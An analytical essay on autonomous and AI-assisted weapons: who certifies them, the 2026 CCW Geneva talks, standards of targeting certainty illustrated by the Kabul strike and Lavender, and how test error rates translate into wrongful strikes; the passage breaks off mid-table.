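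On 5 June 2026 the White House memorandum NSPM-11 ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days, a deadline that passed on 3 September, and to review it every year after that, according to CSIS. Yearly reviews should keep the rules closer to the technology, but a system's papers will need to state which edition of the directive it was approved under.

Britain's Ministry of Defence took a wider approach in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI, which covers AI across defence rather than in weapons alone. The list of suspected radars at headquarters would therefore come under it. The directive makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the ministry and has project teams assess a system's risks throughout its life. That seems the better starting point for decision-support systems, because a commander can at least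 ask for the name of the person who accepted the risk. The directive doesn't replace the Article 36 review, which Britain must carry out as a party to the Protocol.

### The test office and the new command

People who have spent years building or buying a weapon usually want it to pass its tests. The Pentagon therefore has a test office, led by the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, that answers to neither the programme nor the service behind it. Under the 2023 directive, this office oversees the standards for realistic trials, approves the operational test plans of major programmes, and evaluates whether the weapons under its oversight have met the standards.

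In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, roughly half its previous staff, and ended its contractor support. The Pentagon argued that much of the office's work was redundant or went beyond what the law required. The services run their own trials, so the cut doesn't show that anyone tested a particular weapon badly, but it makes it more likely that only the service that wanted the munition examined it closely. The brigade commander could reasonably ask whether the independent office approved the test plan and, if it didn't, read the trial report more closely.

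The planned Autonomous Warfare Command may change who vouches for a weapon. Vincent reports that Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026 with "service-like authorities", and that its planners aim for initial capability by 1 October 2027. By the end of December 2026 they are to confer with Congress about those authorities and about powers to acquire equipment. Under the directive, the services and Special Operations Command are mainly responsible for testing weapons and certifying operators. If the new command gains similar powers, it could buy and test the same drones it uses in combat.

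Special Operations Command already combines those roles, and a force that has to use what it buys has good reason to want it to work. But the new command's mission statement stresses building unmanned capabilities rapidly and at low cost, and Vincent's account of the planning memo mentions no arrangements for testing. Congress could settle the matter by specifying who outside the command must sign.

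### The supplier's word

Suppliers know things about a system that no range trial will reveal, such as what data it learned from and which faults the engineers have already seen. But they also have an interest in selling it. In an unusual dispute in 2026, however, an American supplier argued for more caution than its customer wanted.

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude language models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, justified the refusal on weapons in February by writing that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to select and engage targets with no person involved, though he allowed that such weapons might one day prove important for national defence. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use, but it insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose and argued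 that a company should not be able to dictate terms for military operations. Hegseth moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that threatens a company's business with other defence contractors, and in March Anthropic went to court.

Amodei and the Pentagon were mostly arguing about different things. Amodei made a claim about performance, though he didn't publish error rates for targeting. The Pentagon claimed the authority to use a model for any lawful purpose. A commander could accept the Pentagon's whole position and still have no evidence that Claude can tell a radar from a truck.

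A supplier's refusal is some evidence that its system is unreliable, because the company has seen the system fail and gives up revenue by saying so. It is weak evidence about any particular task, since the company may also be protecting its reputation, and a commander can learn little about a narrow image classifier from a general warning about language models. The practical worry is that a supplier might withdraw a system in the middle of a war. CSIS wants the government to own the software that coordinates drones, partly to insulate it from decisions by company executives. Ownership would secure the supply, but the government would still have to find out how the software behaves, and CSIS separately calls for systematic evaluation after missions.

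Armies may also struggle to get the details from a supplier. In September, Türkiye said it understood the UN text not to require anyone to share source code or training data. Without the training data, testers can still count the munition's mistakes, but they will find it harder to predict what will cause more.

### Who signs for what

For the munition over the box, the facts divide roughly like this.

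| What somebody has to establish | Who can do it | What the commander must add |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the law forbids the weapon, always or under some conditions | Legal reviewers | Whether this attack meets the conditions |
| How often it took trucks for radars | Testers | Whether the trucks, light and weather in the box resemble the trials |
| Which software it runs and what that software learned from | The supplier and the programme office | Whether the munition on the launcher has the same version |
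| Whether the risk is low enough for the weapon to enter service | Senior officials | Whether it is low enough here, for these 4 radars |
| Whether operators know how to use it | The military services | Whether tonight's crew has had the training |

The people who handled the system before the commander could not have filled in the right-hand column, because they did not know about this box. The commander can't fill in the middle column but can insist on a name and a date for each row, and an empty cell there is a better reason for delay than general unease about AI.

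### The Geneva text

Governments have been trying to agree on part of this division of labour at the United Nations in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular kinds of weapon. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to work out the elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The group must reach consensus, so any one state can block the result.

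Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft of 18 December, states should conduct legal reviews and repeat them after changes that significantly affect how a weapon finds and engages targets. They should also test a weapon, including in realistic simulations, and give guidance and training to operators and the chain of command, so that the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood".

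By July 2026, a paragraph in the draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how a weapon operates, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). None of the four had been in the December text. The ICRC urged states to keep them, as did the campaign group in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

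Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability require different evidence. A munition is predictable if its users can say beforehand what it will do in its operating area, and reliable if it does so consistently. It is explainable if someone can say why it made a particular error, such as mistaking a tarpaulin for an antenna. Britain's delegate described traceability as the ability to reconstruct a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, and warned against confusing this with tracing a decision back to a responsible person. Investigators would need such a record after a strike on a truck, but it helps a commander before a strike only if someone kept the records from earlier missions.

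Some delegations doubted that the words belonged in a text about law. Britain pointed out that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, and wanted to include traceability under explainability. The United Arab Emirates had asked what standard of predictability and reliability the paragraph required. France, Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted to add "adequately" or "sufficiently", which makes the requirement achievable but leaves someone else to decide how much is enough. Ukraine, which has more recent experience of war than most of the others, considered the draft common sense because, its delegate said, any responsible user has an interest in a reliable and predictable weapon.

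Utrecht University's delegation gave probably the best answer to the legal objection. Predictability isn't a separate rule in the law of war, but people can't take precautions or weigh expected civilian harm unless they can foresee an attack's effects. The delegation still thought the four labels were too vague to stand alone in one paragraph. It preferred to spread their substance through the text, for instance by having states keep operational logs so they could review how a weapon had functioned.

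Australia and Mexico also wanted to restore the word "realistic" before "simulations" in the testing provision. Utrecht objected to the removal of "variable" before "environments", because a state could then satisfy the text by testing in a narrow range of places. The brigade commander could then receive a munition that had flown only over open desert.

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, circulated a new draft on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he acknowledged that some delegations did not accept the disputed terms as settled in the law of war, but he kept them because they mattered to many others, and added clarification. He also dropped a paragraph that had told states not to manufacture, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. He explained that some states read its "shall" as treaty language,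 and that replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties they already had. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted losing the paragraph, which was the text's most direct instruction to the people who buy weapons.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, and the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. In den Bosch presented it to governments the following week. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of that meeting, he said that the report's measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that a weapon's use and anticipated effects "can be understood". He did not mention the four terms. His summary was too brief to show that they had been removed, but Austria complained at the same meeting that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had brought fundamental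 changes at the last minute. Anyone who wants to hold a supplier to "traceable" or "explainable" should quote the adopted report rather than the July draft.

### From "are understood" to "can be understood"

In den Bosch's reason for the new verb was that understanding is difficult to ensure, and he has a point. Even if an army can prove that it held a course on the munition, it can't prove what an officer learned. It is much easier to check that the manual is clear, that there is a test report a trained person could follow, and that the controls show what the weapon is doing.

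The difference between the two wordings matters when a commander never opens the test report. If states must ensure that people understand the weapon, that requirement has not been met, even before the munition is launched. Under the new wording, states must only ensure that people can understand it, so the state may have done its part and the failure is the commander's. This shifts responsibility from governments and suppliers towards officers. Commanders can still use the new wording to hold suppliers to account, because a supplier has not met it if nobody in the brigade could work out the munition's behaviour, even with training and time.

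The adopted text creates no obligation in either case. Türkiye joined the consensus, stating its understanding that the report neither adds to nor changes existing legal duties. The commander's own duty to seek information still comes from the rules on attacks.

### The November conference

The treaty's parties met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. By early September, more than 70 states had accepted the group's text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In October, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed thirty days of talks over two years to produce a draft protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

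According to Jurist, a legal news service, the conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate one. It put off deciding whether the instrument will bind anyone. Choosing the verb took most of a night. Løvold (2026), a supporter of a treaty, gives the fullest account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two in the morning, the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three.

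Russia says that the law of war already applies fully to weapons with AI, and that nobody has made a convincing case for further restrictions. It accepts that people must have control over such weapons but wants each state to choose how. The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty, according to Jurist, which attributes the failure to both countries. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes it to Russia. Løvold also describes Russia as the country that refused in the last hours, though he blames both countries for weakening the text over the preceding days.

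Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. According to a count by the campaign Stop Killer Robots, cited by Jurist, 98 states supported negotiating one or were open to it. Supporters argue that governments wrote the existing law without automated targeting in mind. Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a significant step forward.

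The ICRC said it regretted the failure to agree on immediate negotiations. It had called the July draft a sufficient basis for starting them, but it wants a treaty to contain more, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It argues that users of these weapons would run a significant risk of striking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.

Løvold concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them outside the convention. Russia and the United States could not veto a treaty made elsewhere, but it would not bind states that declined to join. Those states would probably include some of those whose armies are most likely to send such a munition over a road.

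## How certain is certain enough

The law of war sets no numerical standard for how sure an attacker must be that a target is lawful. The delegates who negotiated Additional Protocol I in the 1970s rejected amendments that would have defined when the presumption of civilian status ends, and they left the meaning of "doubt" unsettled. Armed forces have mostly used adjectives to describe the certainty required. That isn't enough for an AI system, because engineers have to set the software's matching threshold at some value, even if nobody has decided how much doubt is acceptable.

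### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

Positive identification is the standard that orders set for how certain an attacker must be that a target is lawful. The US military adopted the term for ground combat at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and defined it as "reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target". Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, criticise the label, partly from their experience of teaching the law of war to American and allied forces. "Positive" suggests a fixed standard, but the definition requires reasonable certainty, which depends on the circumstances. Some orders also use the term to require more than the law does, which may lead soldiers to confuse policy with law.

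Other wordings are no more exact. Under Britain's military manual, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only in cases of "substantial doubt", and even then this does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. A group of experts who restated the law of air and missile warfare set the threshold at the amount of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hold fire, which is nearly circular. For autonomous weapons, Bruun and colleagues record proposals that users be "reasonably certain" or "sufficiently certain" of the effects.

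American policy has also used a stricter standard, "near certainty". The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) covered strikes outside the United States and outside areas of active hostilities. Except in extraordinary circumstances, it required near certainty that the person targeted was the lawful target and was at the place to be struck. It separately required near certainty that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. Agencies had to agree on procedures for assessing both. The rules that replaced this guidance (White House, 2017) describe such limits as often stricter than the law requires.

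A sergeant at a checkpoint can't calculate a probability, but can understand that orders requiring "near" certainty are stricter than orders requiring "reasonable" certainty. Verbal standards like these can also apply to situations that nobody foresaw. But two officers can read the same phrase, look at the same screen and reach opposite decisions without either clearly breaking the order.

### The Kabul strike

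On 26 August 2021, during the evacuation of Afghanistan, the local branch of Islamic State (ISIS-K) attacked Kabul airport and killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians. Three days later, American drones followed a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours, then one destroyed it with a missile. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

Frank McKenzie, then head of US Central Command, concluded that his people had met the standard of reasonable certainty, and he explained why at a press briefing three weeks after the strike. According to the transcript, CENTCOM's *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command* (2021), leaders at the airport and in the strike cell had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in 36 hours, some of them conflicting. A white Corolla came up repeatedly. The car that was struck had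 stopped at a compound that McKenzie still linked to ISIS-K, and men had later loaded it with what the strike cell took for explosives. He called the strike a tragic mistake but said it was "not a rushed strike".

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reviews the evidence against him. The Corolla he drove is the most common car in Afghanistan. The suspicious bag was a laptop bag from his boss, and the supposed explosives were water containers he had filled because the supply at his home was erratic. The strike cell did not know that one of his stops was his employer's office.

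The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports his finding that the cell had built one assumption on another over the eight hours. Every stop Ahmadi made fitted the theory that he was a bomber, and the cell became much more confident of it than the evidence justified. The stops fitted an aid worker's ordinary day about equally well, so they should hardly have changed the probability that he was a bomber.

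The second judgement, about bystanders, was also wrong. The cell believed the area was clear of civilians, but Said confirmed that children were visible on the footage two minutes before the launch, though he thought they were easy to miss.

McKenzie expected that later strikes in Afghanistan would probably have to meet a higher standard. Stricter wording would help if it required people to do something different, such as watching for another day or having a separate team argue that the driver is innocent, which Said recommended. It would help less if it only required them to feel surer. The strike cell's members were sincerely convinced, so they might well have reported near certainty too. Asking for a number would not necessarily have worked better, since a team that mistook water for explosives could also have reported 95 per cent confidence.

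### Letting the threshold move

Schmitt and Schauss argue that the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept, so no single threshold applies to every attack. They point out that proportionality already works like this, because the law tolerates more expected civilian harm when the anticipated military advantage is greater. Their approach also fits the ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, which says the acceptable level of doubt depends on the available intelligence, the urgency and the harm that a wrong decision would do to the attacker's own troops or to protected people.

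As an alternative to a sliding scale, the legal scholar Geoffrey Corn borrows a ladder of standards from American law on police searches. Attacking enemy soldiers and equipment would require only reasonable suspicion. Attacking objects that normally serve civilians would require probable cause, and attacking civilians suspected of joining the fighting would require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the suspicion is more likely than not to be correct. Attacking unconventional targets far from active hostilities would require something like clear and convincing proof. Corn's ladder is easier to teach than a sliding scale, but it sorts targets by kind, so the same standard applies to a radar about to guide a missile onto a helicopter and a radar that is switched off.

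Schmitt and Schauss write their own scale as an inequality, in which an attack is justified when the value of the desired effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, exceeds the value of the unintended harm multiplied by its probability. The probability of achieving the effect depends on whether the attacker has identified the target correctly, whether the strike destroys it, and how closely its destruction is connected to the result the attacker wants. For example, killing an insurgent leader does little lasting damage if the group can replace him within a week. The probability of unintended harm depends on whether the attacker has misidentified the target and whether the strike then destroys it.

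A simpler threshold follows from this. If the strike is equally likely to destroy a right target and a wrong one, that probability appears on both sides and cancels out. Let *p* be the probability that the target is lawful, *B* the benefit of a rightful strike (already discounted for the possibility that the enemy just replaces what it lost), and *H* the harm of a wrongful one. Holding fire counts as zero. The attack is then worth making if

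*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives *pB* > *H* − *pH*. Moving *pH* to the left gives *p*(*H* + *B*) > *H*, and dividing by (*H* + *B*) gives

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

Only the ratio of *H* to *B* matters.

| Harm of a wrongful strike, compared with the benefit of a rightful one | Probability that the target is lawful must exceed |
|---|---|
| One third as great | 0.25 |
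| Equal | 0.50 |
| 9 times as great | 0.90 |
| 99 times as great | 0.99 |

At its trial rates, the brigade commander's loitering munition would strike about 4 radars and 2 trucks in the box, so about two in three strikes would be rightful, though the trials may overstate its performance. A commander who thinks killing a truck driver is nine times as bad as destroying a radar is good needs at least a 0.9 probability that a strike would be rightful, and so should refuse to release the munition. By the same formula, releasing it at two in three makes sense only if the commander thinks a wrongful strike is less than about twice as bad as a rightful one is good, and a commander might find that hard to write down and sign.

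Schmitt and Schauss warn against applying their inequalities mechanically, since nobody can measure the value of an attack's effect precisely. They offer the inequalities as a way of thinking and do not try to identify the point at which an attacker is certain enough. The warning is fair, but rough values can still settle some cases. If the commander can say only that the harm is between 5 and 20 times the benefit, the threshold for certainty lies between about 0.83 and 0.95, so a certainty of two in three is too low across the whole range.

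The threshold also depends on the alternatives and the time available. Suppose the commander could instead send a surveillance drone for a second look, and that doing so is worth *W* on the same scale. The attack's expected value must then exceed *W* rather than zero, and the threshold becomes (*H* + *W*) / (*H* + *B*). If *H* is nine times *B* and a second look is worth half as much as a rightful strike now, the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.95. If the second look is worth as much as the strike, the threshold reaches 1 and no amount of certainty justifies attacking at once. Urgency lowers the threshold, because a second look is worth little if the helicopters take off in ten minutes.

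### When the stakes are high enough to shoot a probable civilian

The first row of the table is disturbing because, when *B* is three times *H*, the attacker may fire on someone who is three times as likely to be innocent as guilty. For example, a man walking towards a checkpoint may be carrying a bomb that would kill three soldiers. If every life counts the same, and the bomber's own life is left out, the formula permits a guard to shoot him when the probability that he is carrying a bomb is above 25 per cent.

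Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, criticises this way of balancing and proposes what he calls deontological targeting. (Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the better result.) Under this approach, soldiers may not intentionally kill anyone they believe to be a civilian, or anyone they do not reasonably believe to be a combatant. No military advantage lowers this minimum standard. Schmitt and Schauss report that in a later book he calls for evidence that clearly outweighs the opposing evidence and is strong enough to justify forming a belief at all.

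Above the minimum, the certainty Haque requires depends on the harm that could come from wrongly attacking or wrongly holding back. He holds that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop someone who may go on to kill an innocent person, so his threshold rises quickly as the target becomes less important. A reasonable belief might be enough to attack an insurgent leader if there is no time to learn more, while attacking a clerk in the same organisation might require near certainty.

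Schmitt and Schauss object that Haque brings in ideas from outside the law. They think a balance between military necessity and humanity reflects the existing rules more faithfully. They are probably right about what states have agreed to, but that doesn't show that the balance is a good one, and a commander may also want to know whether it is.

In *Deontological Distinction in War*, Ferzan (2019) keeps a minimum standard of certainty but bases it on a preponderance of the evidence rather than on the soldier's beliefs. She argues that this minimum already accounts for the difference between killing and letting die, so giving that difference more weight above the minimum would count it twice. Even if it didn't, she gives the difference little weight when the people at risk are fellow soldiers, because combatants owe one another special duties.

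Seth Lazar (2018), in *In dubious battle*, argues that a fixed standard for deciding when to kill, like the criminal courts' "beyond a reasonable doubt", faces insurmountable obstacles. He finds more promise in fitting deontological ethics into decision theory, an approach that resembles the formula. His book *Sparing Civilians* opens with the sentence "Killing civilians is worse than killing soldiers" (quoted in Frowe, 2018, *Symposium on Seth Lazar's Sparing Civilians*). His dispute with a simple balance is therefore largely about what goes into *H*.

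In the checkpoint case, if killing an innocent man counts ten times as heavily as failing to save a soldier, the threshold rises from 0.25 to 10/13, or about 0.77. But if the bomb would kill a hundred soldiers, it falls to 10/110, about 0.09, and the guard may again shoot a man who is almost certainly innocent. A heavier weight therefore stops protecting civilians when enough soldiers' lives are at risk. To rule such cases out altogether, the threshold has to be the higher of *H* / (*H* + *B*) and a fixed minimum, which on Ferzan's account would be about 0.5.

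At a probability of 0.4, the floor forbids a shot that would, on average, save 40 soldiers and kill 0.6 innocent people. Some people will think that absurd. But attackers usually estimate *B* themselves, under pressure, and they have an obvious interest in a large figure. A floor limits the damage that exaggeration can do, which is a good reason for an army to adopt one even if philosophers disagree.

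It is less clear how Haque's floor applies to the munition, because nobody forms a belief about the particular vehicle before the munition dives. The commander can believe only that about two thirds of the vehicles it strikes will be radars. That might satisfy a preponderance standard on average, but it is doubtful that the evidence for striking each driver "clearly" outweighs the evidence against.

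### A fixed error rate

A procurement office can write into a contract that a munition must misclassify no more than 1 truck in 100, and testers can check whether it meets that limit, but the office can't write in "reasonable certainty". A fixed limit also gives the supplier a definite standard to meet, and it stays the same when a commander is impatient for results.

It is hard to choose which error to limit. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a weapon that recognises 99 per cent of enemy armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Someone could truthfully advertise it as 99 per cent accurate. Even the average error rate across all civilian vehicles might look acceptable if school buses were a small part of the traffic.

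Trumbull's remedy is to change how the weapon is used. Flying it at night makes it unlikely that any bus it strikes is carrying children, and keeping it 500 feet away from schools avoids most parked buses. In the formula, the first measure reduces *H* and the second raises *p*. The weapon's error rate on school buses stays at one in ten. A limit on the error rate alone would rule out the weapon everywhere, even over a desert with no buses.

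A limit per truck can also allow too many wrongful strikes. The brigade's munition, at 1 truck in 200, would pass a limit of 1 in 100 but would probably hit about 2 of the 400 trucks in the box. If there were only 40 trucks, it would hit one truck in every five missions, on average. A limit per truck is useful to a buyer, but the commander needs a limit on the number of wrongful strikes expected in the operation.

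### Lavender

The best-known reported use of a fixed rate in war is Israel's Lavender, whose accuracy and purpose are disputed. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war. They described software that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. They said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had marked and found it was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then approved sweeping use of its lists, and one source said that "mistakes were treated statistically".

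The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. In a reply to the *Guardian*, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It called the supposed system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of each target's military advantage and expected civilian harm. The officers' accounts of very brief checks conflict with that. Even if the IDF describes its directives accurately, practice may have differed, but anonymous testimony can't prove that it did.

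If the officers are right, the acceptance test was poor even by its own logic. A probability of 0.9 meets the threshold only if a wrongful strike is at most nine times as bad as a rightful one is good. Most of the people on the list were reportedly junior, and one officer called them "garbage targets" because they mattered so little to the fighting, so the benefit of a rightful strike (*B*) was small. The harm of a wrongful one (*H*) was large because the army often attacked people at home with their families. A ratio of 9 to 1 therefore looks far too low.

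Harm to bystanders raises the threshold further. Two of the sources said that the army permitted the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative. Those people would die whether or not the man on the list was a militant, so their deaths enter the formula in the same place as *W*, the value of the alternative. If that harm alone is greater than the benefit of killing him, the threshold passes 1, and even perfect identification would not justify the strike. The legal test of proportionality is whether the harm is excessive, which is not the same as subtracting one number from another. The IDF said that it does not attack when the expected harm is excessive, but a commander cannot determine that from identification accuracy, however high.

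The 90 per cent figure is also less informative than it looks because, according to +972, it measured affiliation with Hamas. The sources said the working definition of an operative was sometimes broad enough to include police officers and civil defence workers, and one said that data on civil defence workers had been used in training. The system could therefore be scored as correct for identifying a man who was not a lawful target.

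An average also combines people for whom the evidence is strong with people for whom it is weak. Suppose a list has 1,000 people, and the software is right about 776 of the 800 with the highest ratings and 124 of the other 200. It is right about 90 per cent of the list, but the probability that it is right about any one person in the lower group is only 62 per cent. One senior officer told the magazine that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". Lowering the threshold would have added people with lower ratings, about whom the original sample showed little or nothing.

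A person who accepts a one-in-ten risk of error in a single urgent case has not agreed to that error rate across thousands of cases. The sources said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. If the sampled error rate held for all of them, about 3,700 did not belong on the list.

A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, argues that an army needs a settled procedure for using such recommendations whether the error rate is 10 per cent or 1 per cent. An army does need a procedure in both cases, but the rate still matters a great deal to the people on the list, because over 37,000 names the difference is more than 3,000 people.

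### As good as a person

The senior officer also defended the system. He said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone there had lost someone. His argument suggests another way to set the threshold: use an AI system wherever it makes no more mistakes than the people it would replace.

This standard is appealing because it requires nothing that armies don't already accept, and it avoids rejecting a machine for faults that people have too. The Kabul strike shows how bad human judgement can be, even with six drones and eight hours of surveillance. An army that refused a better system because it wasn't perfect would be accepting more civilian deaths.

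The comparison is difficult to make, though. As Bo pointed out in her reply to Heller, nobody has good figures for human error in targeting. The machine may also face a different set of cases. Suppose an officer watching a screen mistakes 1 truck in 100 for a radar, twice the munition's rate, but has time to examine only 50 trucks a night. The officer makes half a mistake a night on average, while the munition passes over all 400 trucks and makes two. The munition would also find more radars, so a fair comparison would count wrongful strikes per radar destroyed. It would also have to allow for what officers can do, such as ask for another camera angle or decide not to fire.

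People and machines also tend to make different patterns of errors. A dozen munitions running the same software might all misidentify the same tarpaulin, but a dozen officers would not all make that mistake. Human performance is a sensible minimum, since an army should hesitate to field anything worse. But matching it is a weak reason to field a new system, especially one that will make far more decisions than the old one did.

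### A target at 0.94

The Cove's article imagines an Australian commander who receives a recommendation from an ally's system at 02:47, with a confidence of "point nine four", and has ninety seconds to decide. The article criticises published Australian doctrine for not yet stating what standard the commander must meet. If the standard were 0.9, this target would seem to meet it.

It passes only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A calibrated system would be correct on about 94 of every 100 targets that it scores at 0.94. Suppose the commander thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the system is working as it did in its tests, and a 20 per cent chance that something has changed and its answers are now no better than a coin toss. The probability that the target is lawful is then 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 0.85, so it now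 fails.

The combined number from that calculation may be enough for a single strike, but over many strikes it doesn't show whether the errors are scattered or come all at once. Suppose two systems each recommend 100 targets a day, with a 0.9 probability of being right about any one of them. The first makes unrelated mistakes, so about 10 of its targets are wrong each day. The second is right about every target nine days out of ten, but on the tenth day a fault makes it wrong about all 100. The average is the same, but nobody should treat the two as equally safe. Checking a few targets each morning would catch most of the danger from the second system but would do little about the first system's scattered errors.

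The commander needs one threshold for the target and another for the system. The first applies to the probability that a particular vehicle or person has been identified correctly, which more observation can raise. The second applies to confidence that the system's error rates, or its confidence scores, hold under the present conditions. Raising that confidence takes trials or a record of what earlier strikes actually hit, and another look at the same truck adds almost nothing. An order might require a probability of 0.9 for each target and 95 per cent confidence that the system misclassifies no more than 1 truck in 200 on roads like these. The system could fail the second requirement even when every target on the screen is at 0.99.

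An officer using the decision-support system at brigade headquarters can apply the target threshold to each suspected radar, but for the munition, the engineers have already set that threshold in the software. The commander can still apply the threshold for the system and choose where and when to use it. A commander who authorises the munition without knowing what target threshold the engineers chose has effectively accepted their judgement about how much weight to give a truck driver's life.

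### Writing the number down

Bruun and colleagues found that experts disagree over whether the law should have an explicit standard of knowledge. Some want one because it would help investigators tell an accident from a violation. Others fear that it would take away flexibility that users need on the battlefield. A force can get some of the benefit without changing the law by putting a figure in its own orders and allowing a named officer to depart from it and record why.

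The main benefit of a written numerical minimum is that people can see when it changes. If Lavender's users did lower the threshold to produce more targets, a named person would have had to approve the change. An army that records a probability for each strike can also check its judgement later, by seeing whether the strikes it rated at 0.95 were right 95 per cent of the time. "Reasonable certainty" can't be checked in this way, and after the Kabul strike the military could report both that it had met the standard and that it had killed the wrong people.

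A figure on a screen can look more objective than it is. A threshold of 0.9 depends on someone's view that a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a rightful one is good, and on someone's definition of a lawful target. An officer who sees a score of 0.91 may not question either. It would be safer for the brigade's orders to state the ratio and the definition beside the threshold. Then, if headquarters later wanted the munition to attack the enemy's supply trucks, which are worth less than radars and look much more like the farmers' vehicles, the staff could see that 0.9 was too low.

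## Judging reliability from test results

A supplier could truthfully advertise the brigade's munition as almost 99 per cent accurate, because in trials it correctly classed 2,370 of 2,400 vehicles (380 of 400 radar vehicles and 1,990 of 2,000 trucks). *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the US Department of Defense's manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, defines accuracy in the same way, as the percentage of correct classifications over a specific dataset.

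A munition with a dead sensor would score slightly higher than the one in the box. It would flag nothing, so it would be right about all 400 trucks and wrong about the 4 radars, an accuracy of 99.0 per cent. When almost everything in an area is a non-target, accuracy mostly measures how often the system leaves non-targets alone, and a system that can't detect targets can still do that every time.

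### From error rates to strikes

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of real targets that a system recognises. The munition recognised 380 out of 400, or 95 per cent, and its false-positive rate is 10 out of 2,000, or 0.5 per cent. The commander also needs to know the precision, which is the share of flagged vehicles that really are radars. Precision depends on how many radars and other vehicles are in the box.

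Suppose the munition examines each vehicle once. It should then flag

4 × 0.95 = 3.8 radars

400 × 0.005 = 2 trucks

so the share of its targets that are real is 3.8 / (3.8 + 2), or about 66 per cent. That is well below the 0.9 threshold worked out earlier.

On the test range, 380 of the 390 vehicles the system flagged were radars, a precision of 97 per cent. The software was the same as in the box, but the testers had supplied one radar for every five trucks, and the box has one for every hundred. The proportion of radars among the vehicles is called the base rate. The 97 per cent precision a test officer quotes therefore depends partly on how many trucks were on the range.

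A munition can dive only once, so 66 per cent is roughly the chance that whatever it hits is a radar, provided it meets the vehicles in random order. The figure also assumes that it looks at each vehicle only once, which is more doubtful because a loitering munition circles. If it looked at every truck ten times and each look carried a fresh 0.5 per cent risk of error, it would flag about 20 trucks instead of 2. If its mistakes came from features of particular trucks, such as a load that always looks like an antenna, further looks would add hardly any false alarms. The real number of trucks flagged is probably between these two cases, and the commander can't narrow it down without knowing whether the testers counted a trial as one image, one pass or one whole flight.

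### Allowing for luck

Ten errors in 2,000 trucks gives an estimated false-positive rate of 0.5 per cent, but the testers may have been lucky. If the true rate were 0.85 per cent, they would expect 17 errors in 2,000 trucks, but about one time in twenty they would see 10 or fewer. At any higher rate, a result this good would be rarer still. Statisticians therefore call 0.85 per cent the upper 95 per cent confidence bound.

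At that rate the munition would flag 3.4 trucks in the box, and the share of its targets that are radars would fall to 3.8 / 7.2, or about 53 per cent. The true detection rate might also be lower than the measured one, but its lower bound is about 93 per cent, which would reduce the number of radars flagged by less than 0.1, so nearly all of the uncertainty that matters here is about how many trucks the munition would flag.

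| Trucks in the box | Share of flagged vehicles that are radars, at the trial rate (0.5%) | The same share at the upper bound (0.85%) |
|---|---|---|
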